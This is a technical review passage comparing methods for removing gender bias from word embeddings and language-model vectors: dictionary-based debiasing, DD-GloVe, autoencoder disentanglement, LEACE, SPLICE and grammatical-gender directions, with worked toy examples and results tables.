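Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, used no list of gendered words at all. They assumed that dictionary definitions are free of bias. For each word w, they turn its WordNet definition into a vector s(w), a weighted average of the vectors of the words in it, with more weight on rare words. An encoder E then produces the debiased vector. Its training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

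- **Reconstruction**, ‖w − D₁(E(w))‖², where the decoder D₁ tries to recover the original vector.
- **Agreement**, ‖s(w) − D₂(E(w))‖², where a second decoder tries to recover the definition.
- **Orthogonality**, (E(φ)·E(w))², where φ is the part of w at right angles to s(w).

(The printed formula for φ divides by the length of s(w) where it should divide by the squared length, so it gives a right angle only if s(w) has length one.)

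The third loss treats everything missing from a word's definition as possible bias. Without the encoder, φ·w equals ‖φ‖², so the loss is small only when a word has little content beyond its definition. Suppose *cake* is (0.3, 1, 2), where the entries stand for gender, weddings and everything else, and its definition mentions only food, so s = (0, 0, 1). Then φ = (0.3, 1, 0), and a small training step on this loss shrinks the gender and wedding entries by the same percentage. *Honeymoon* is more likely to keep its wedding meaning, because any definition of it has to mention marriage. Using a dictionary therefore protects a word's defined meaning but not its looser associations.

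In practice the method changes little. Kaneko and Bollegala gave reconstruction a weight of 0.99998 and each of the other losses 0.00001. They note that the losses have different scales, but even with the scaling factors they report, orthogonality would count for about 4% as much as reconstruction, and agreement for about 0.05%. On WEAT's maths and arts test, bias fell from 0.85 to 0.53 in word2vec and from 1.14 to 0.86 in fastText, but rose from 0.43 to 0.82 in GloVe. Accuracy on the full SemBias test rose by at most 1.2 points.

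Most word-similarity scores improved. With GloVe, SimLex-999 rose from 39.5 to 45.1 and WordSim-353 from 60.6 to 68.9. (The rows for RG65 and Rare Words are identical, so one is almost certainly a copying error.) Kaneko and Bollegala credit the definitions, but reconstruction alone may explain much of the gain, as their earlier paper *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) suggests.

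Definitions can also contain the gender associations that a user wants to remove. WordNet describes a homemaker as a wife, and one of its senses of *nurse* is "a woman who is the custodian of children". Kaneko and Bollegala suggest that such definitions explain why some occupations were still strongly associated with women after debiasing, and that combining several dictionaries might help.

### Finding gendered words from one pair

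An, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Bias-reduced Word Embeddings Using Dictionary Definitions*, also objected that if s(w) is an average of biased word vectors, it is biased too, even when the definition mentions no gender. They found that in ordinary GloVe, the gender bias of occupation words correlated strongly with that of their definition vectors. Their method, DD-GloVe, therefore trains the embedding from scratch, so that the definition vectors change along with the word vectors.

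It also replaces the hand-made list of gendered words with a search that starts from one pair, *she* and *he*:

1. Compute s(w) for every defined word, as the plain average of the vectors of the words in its definition, leaving out words such as *the*.
2. Score each word by cos(s(w), s(*she*)) − cos(s(w), s(*he*)).
3. Take the 30 words with the highest scores as female and the 30 with the lowest as male.
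4. Set the gender direction g to the average female vector minus the average male vector.

An and colleagues run the search once, at the start of training. The word vectors are still random then, so two definition vectors are similar mainly if the definitions share words.

Many of the resulting words carry meaning besides gender. The female words include *ex-wife*, *wife*, *witch*, *maids*, *hens*, *nun* and *waitress*, and the male ones include *wizard*, *headmaster*, *statesman*, *policeman*, *stallion* and *widower*. Only eight words on each side have their counterpart on the other, so most of the extra meaning does not cancel out, and the direction contrasts maids and waitresses with statesmen and policemen.

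The large number of words does limit the damage. Four of the female words are about marriage or engagement, compared with two of the male ones. If each of these six had a wedding entry of 2 and every word had a gender entry of 1 or −1, g would be (2, 0.13, 0). Projection removal with this direction would remove only about 2% of the wedding meaning of *cake*.

DD-GloVe does not remove g from every word. It adds four terms to GloVe's training:

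- The **projection loss** makes a word's component along g match that of its definition vector. For a word with no definition, the target is zero.
- The **orthogonal loss**, (φ·w)², penalises whatever the definition lacks, as in Kaneko and Bollegala's method.
- The **definition loss** pulls w towards s(w).
- A **weight on word counts** makes *nurse* near *she* count for slightly less and *nurse* near *he* for slightly more, as long as *nurse* leans further female than its definition.

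The projection loss does most of the debiasing. Without it, the WEAT score for career and family words was 1.76, about the same as the 1.74 of ordinary GloVe. With all four loss terms, the score was 1.25. The dictionary thus mainly identifies which words should have gender, much like a list of protected words. An and colleagues checked how well it does this and found that the definitions of 39 of 40 stereotyped occupations contained no gendered word, while those of 327 of 379 gendered words did.

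When An and colleagues used the orthogonal loss alone with a high weight, it removed a good deal of meaning and hardly any gender bias, as the example with *cake* suggests it would. Accuracy on analogies about meaning fell from 79.3% to 71.6%, while the WEAT score fell only to 1.68. In the full method, they keep the weight of this loss very low.

| Embedding | WEAT, career and family | Gap in the pronoun task | Clustering of stereotyped words | Grouping words into categories (BLESS) |
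|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.74 | 11.1 points | 99.9% | 83.5 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 1.38 | 2.6 points | 56.3% | 79.5 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's dictionary method | 1.68 | 9.1 points | 99.9% | 83.0 |
| DD-GloVe | 1.25 | 7.9 points | 60.7% | 76.0 |

DD-GloVe has the best WEAT score, but that test uses first names to represent gender. Only 92,140 of the 400,000 words in the vocabulary have definitions, and most first names probably do not. The projection loss would then push the names towards zero gender, which could lower the score even if words such as *career* and *family* stayed the same. On the pronoun task, which does not have this problem, DD-GloVe improves much less than Double-Hard Debias.

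The drop from 83.5 to 76.0 on BLESS is the largest sign of lost meaning, although two of the other three category tests improved slightly. A program that sorts newsgroup posts by topic scored 74.5 with DD-GloVe and 74.2 with GloVe. Sorting posts comes closer to testing topical meaning than tagging or chunking does, but An and colleagues trained the program on each embedding, so it could adapt to the new vectors.

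When a method starts from one pair, the result also depends on which pair is chosen. *She–he* gave a WEAT score of 1.25 and *girl–boy* 1.38, but *woman–man* gave 1.69 and *mother–father* 1.71, and these last two scores are hardly better than with no debiasing. An and colleagues attribute this to broad definitions. *Man*, for example, can mean a human being of either sex.

### Separating gender from meaning with an autoencoder

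Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, reserve a fixed part of each vector for gender. Their encoder turns a word into 300 new numbers, 295 for meaning and five for gender. Unlike the gender-preserving autoencoder of 2019, it uses Zhao and colleagues' gendered words as pairs. Training has four aims:

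- The two words in a pair should have the same 295 meaning numbers.
- A classifier should be able to tell male words from female ones by the five gender numbers.
- Another network should be unable to predict the gender numbers from the meaning numbers.
- A decoder should be able to recover the original vector from all 300.

In a second stage, the method keeps the gender of listed words and makes a counterfactual version of each neutral word by changing its gender numbers. If the classifier rated the original 0.8 on a scale from female to male, the counterfactual should get 0.2. The neutral word's debiased vector is the midpoint between the decoded original and the decoded counterfactual.

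This setup protects the wedding meaning that *bride* and *bridegroom* share, because it belongs in the 295 meaning numbers. The problem is meaning that only one word in a pair has. The meaning numbers of *grandmother* and *grandfather* should be equal, but the decoder still has to reproduce both words, so the legal sense of *grandfather* has to go into the gender numbers.

One version of the method also pushes the difference between a word and its counterfactual toward the direction of the average pair difference. Suppose the pairs are mismatched, so that this average is (2, 1, 0), as it was for *bride* and a *bridegroom* with less wedding meaning, and that the classifier responds only to the first entry. The counterfactual of *cake* is then (−0.3, 0.7, 2), and the midpoint is (0, 0.85, 2). *Cake* loses 15% of its wedding meaning and has no gender lean. Projection removal with the same pair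 removed 32% and left a male lean of 0.34. In a real embedding, the classifier also has to learn gender from the mismatched pairs, so it will separate gender from other meaning less cleanly.

On SemBias, this linear version chose the gendered pair every time, even on the 40 held-out items. The held-out result is surprising because the method should treat unlisted gendered words as neutral and move them to the midpoint. But the test compares only cosines, so a small remaining difference could be enough to identify the gendered pair. A second version, which allows the gender difference to follow a curve, scored 92.0% on the full test and 62.5% on the held-out items.

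Shin and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge analogies that the embeddings produced. This is a rare direct test of whether the output still makes sense. Higher figures are better in both columns:

| Embedding | Free of gender bias | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.447 | 0.875 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.491 | 0.652 |
| Karve and colleagues' method | 0.552 | 0.827 |
| Dev and Phillips's subtraction method (2019) | 0.610 | 0.761 |
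| Shin and colleagues, linear | 0.644 | 0.683 |
| Shin and colleagues, curved | 0.615 | 0.744 |

The values in the second column fall by 22% for the linear version and 15% for the curved one, although the abstract claims debiasing "without loss of semantic information". Dev and Phillips's much simpler method, which subtracts a gender vector based on first names, does about as well as the curved version on both measures.

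### Linear guardedness and LEACE

Researchers who remove concepts from the internal vectors of language models usually learn the concept from labelled examples. For gender, each vector x has a label z, such as 1 for female and 0 for male. A linear classifier predicts z from a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant. Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier can use x to achieve a lower average loss than is possible by always giving the same prediction, for the standard convex losses used in training.

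This is true exactly when the covariance between x and z is zero. Squared error shows why. With weights θ and the best constant, the average error is

Var(z) − 2θ·σ + θᵀΣθ

where σ is the covariance between x and z and Σ is the covariance matrix of x. If σ is zero, the error is smallest at θ = 0, so the classifier gains nothing from the vector. With two groups, σ is a multiple of δ, the average female vector minus the average male vector. Guardedness therefore requires the two averages to be equal.

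A word's gender can still be guessed from a linear score when female and male words have the same average. Suppose three female words score −1, −1 and 2, and three male words each score 0. Both groups average zero, but labeling every word that scores below −0.5 as female, and the rest as male, gets five of the six right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that linear scores can rank the members of two groups differently even when the group averages are equal.

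Projection removal along δ equalises the averages, and so do many other transformations. LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, introduced, is the one that changes the vectors least on average. For two groups, it subtracts some amount of δ from each vector:

x′ = x − (c·(x − μ)) δ

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and c determines how much to subtract. To remove δ completely, c·δ has to equal 1. The average squared change is cᵀΣc times the squared length of δ, and the choice that makes it smallest is

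c = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The amount subtracted therefore depends on how strongly the whole vector predicts the label, allowing for correlations between its entries, whereas ordinary projection removal uses only the vector's dot product with δ.

If the labelled examples are male and female words from matched pairs, δ is the average pair difference. The guarantee covers only the labelled examples, which is a serious limit when the lists are short. In 300 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 446 vectors into almost any two groups. Fitting LEACE to the Zhao lists would therefore capture many chance patterns and might leave a lot of gender information in *nurse*.

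A user could label stereotyped words instead, such as the 1,000 in Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, but δ would then partly be a contrast between sport and clothing.

### Labelling *bride* as female

Labels can bring back the entanglement between gender and weddings. Suppose a user labels four words:

- female: *she* = (1, 0, 0) and *bride* = (1, 2, 0)
- male: *he* = (−1, 0, 0) and *policeman* = (−1, 0, 0), leaving policing aside

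The female average is (1, 1, 0) and the male average is (−1, 0, 0), so δ = (2, 1, 0), the same tilted direction as in the mismatched pair. The direction is tilted because the male list has no wedding word. Replacing *policeman* with *bridegroom* = (−1, 2, 0) gives δ = (2, 0, 0), and *cake* becomes (0, 1, 2), which is ideal.

LEACE limits the damage when the lists do not match. For the four labelled words, the first entry predicts the label perfectly, so c = (0.5, 0, 0). LEACE subtracts 0.15 times δ from *cake* and leaves (0, 0.85, 2). The midpoint in Shin and colleagues' method gives the same result.

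It cannot avoid the remaining 15% loss, because equal averages also require removing the female list's extra wedding meaning. Without that requirement, a user could remove only the component along c. *Cake* would then be (0, 1, 2), but the wedding entry would still average 1 for the female words and 0 for the male words, so a classifier could use weddings as a clue to gender. In this example, the user cannot both keep all of the wedding meaning and guarantee guardedness.

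### Protecting a second label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second label y for what the vectors should still predict, such as a person's occupation. Their method is called SPLICE in the paper and SPLINCE in later work, including *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. It looks for the matrix P that changes centred vectors least on average while meeting two conditions:

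P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The first condition is guardedness, which is the only one of the two that LEACE meets. The second is that the covariance between the vectors and the task label stays unchanged.

The method works in three steps:

1. Whiten the vectors, which means rescaling and mixing their entries so that all entries have variance one and no two are correlated. Let a be the covariance with z after this step, and b the covariance with y.
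2. Take the part of a at right angles to b, e = a − ((a·b)/(b·b)) b, and change each whitened vector u to u − ((e·u)/(e·a)) a.
3. Undo the whitening.

The formula in step 2 turns a into zero, and it leaves b unchanged because e is at right angles to b. Using a in place of e would give LEACE. These formulas are for one concept and one task label. The paper's general solution does the same with several of each, provided the concept and task directions do not overlap after whitening.

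If a and b are nearly parallel, e is very short, and the method may have to change the vectors a lot. When the angle between a and b is 10 degrees, the largest change to a whitened vector of a given length is about six times as large as with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort vectors because it prioritizes the task label over keeping changes small.

A user could try to protect the wedding meaning with such a label. If the covariance with the label is (0, 1, 0) in the four-word example, SPLICE gives the same result as LEACE, because a and b are at right angles after whitening. *Cake* still loses 15% of its wedding entry. SPLICE guarantees only that the covariance with the label across all examples does not change, so a single word can still lose meaning.

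The outcome is worse if *bride* is the only word with the wedding label. The covariance to preserve is then (0.25, 0.375, 0), which includes gender. SPLICE leaves *bride* unchanged at (1, 2, 0) and moves *she* to (−1, −1, 0) and *cake* to (0.35, 1.03, 2), so *cake* leans more female than before. The method has met both conditions, since the female and male averages are equal and the covariance with the wedding label is unchanged. The examples for a protected topic therefore need to include male, female and neutral words in balanced numbers.

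*Erasing the Wrong Thing* imposes its constraint within each group of examples that share a task label, so the removal depends on the task. For a word list, this would mean comparing female wedding words only with male wedding words, as subtracting *bridegroom* from *bride* does.

### Experiments on occupations

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on vectors from language models, not on static embeddings. In one experiment, they trained BERT to tell whether an online biography belonged to a professor, removed gender from BERT's last layer, and retrained the final classifier with a penalty on large weights. They varied how strongly gender and occupation were correlated in the training data but kept them unrelated in the test data.

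When 90% of the men and 10% of the women in the training data were professors, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance with occupation, and projection removal along δ kept 0.1%. SPLICE kept all of it by design. It was also more accurate than the other two methods, overall and for the group on which the classifier did worst. Its advantage grew as the link between gender and occupation became stronger.

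The advantage nearly disappeared on the complete dataset, where 28 occupations have their natural link with gender:

| Version, without retraining | Correct occupation | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.3% | 14.2 points |
| Projection removal along δ | 78.4% | 13.3 points |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 points |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 12.4 points |

LEACE already kept nearly all the accuracy, so SPLICE could preserve little more. None of the methods narrowed the gap by much, which shows that linear guardedness guarantees little about fairness between groups.

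Holstege and colleagues also proved that the choice of method makes no difference if a user retrains a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights. All three methods remove the same direction, and an invertible linear map connects their outputs, so the new classifier can make the same predictions from any of them. Protecting a label is therefore useful mainly when the program using the embeddings is not retrained, or when it compares vectors by cosine.

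A second experiment used 320 occupations with two scores from the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues, one for gender by stereotype and one for gender by definition. The researchers gave Llama models openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the odds of *he* and *she* as the next word. They removed the stereotype score and protected the definition score, then tested the result on occupations they had not used to fit the method. The table shows how many times larger the odds of *he* become when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect:

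| Model and method | Stereotype | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| with LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| with SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, original | 3.84 | 20.20 |
| with LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| with SPLICE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| with LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| with SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminate the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE keeps more of the effect of definitions in all three models. But with SPLICE, the effect of definitions is larger than it was originally in the Llama 2 models and smaller in Llama 3, so a model's behaviour can change even when a covariance is kept constant. In a separate test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, SPLICE improved two of three Llama models more than the other methods did. With 40 occupations to protect, its performance fell as the researchers applied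 it to more layers of the model.

### Grammatical gender

In Spanish and French, every noun has a grammatical gender. In Spanish, for example, *luna* (moon) is feminine and *sol* (sun) is masculine. So a gender direction in these languages can mix grammar with the social meaning of gender. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) tried to remove the grammatical part and keep the difference between words such as *actor* and *actriz*.

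They worked with contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence. To find the grammatical direction, they used about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each language, half masculine and half feminine, and no gendered pairs. They put each noun into ten fixed sentence templates so that topic differences between real sentences would not affect the vectors. For comparison, they also used sentences from Wikipedia.

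They then removed the direction by projection and measured two things. The first is how much the gap between masculine and feminine nouns shrank. The second, which they call occupational preservation, is the share of the gap that remained between the two forms of 100 job titles. These are the averages over all models and settings, for three ways of computing the direction:

| Direction | Reduction for nouns | Gap kept for job titles |
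|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 0.930 | 0.821 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 |

The job-title score measures gender, not the meaning of the job. *Actriz* could move away from *teatro* (theatre) without changing the score, as long as its distance from *actor* along the measured direction stayed the same. A score of 1 isn't clearly ideal either, because job titles also have a grammatical gender component, which they should lose.

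The paper also describes the measurement in two ways. In one passage, it measures the remaining gap along the direction just removed, where the gap would be zero by construction for both nouns and job titles. The formulas that follow use a separate direction for social gender, and only these formulas fit the published figures.

Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that best separates two groups. This direction is Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the group averages, and LEACE uses the same vector to calculate how much to subtract. As the four-word example showed, removing this direction does not make the group averages equal, which probably explains why removing it keeps the most for job titles but removes the least from nouns.

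Xiao and Li conclude that templates give the purest direction. When all nouns had equal weight, templates removed more grammatical gender than Wikipedia sentences did in all six combinations of language and model. On the score that combines removal and preservation, however, templates did better in three combinations and Wikipedia sentences in the other three. Templates keep the sentence constant, but they cannot correct for differences between the nouns themselves. Many abstract nouns in Spanish and French are feminine, such as those ending in *-ción* and *-tion*, so the average feminine noun may differ from the average masculine one in abstractness as well as grammar.
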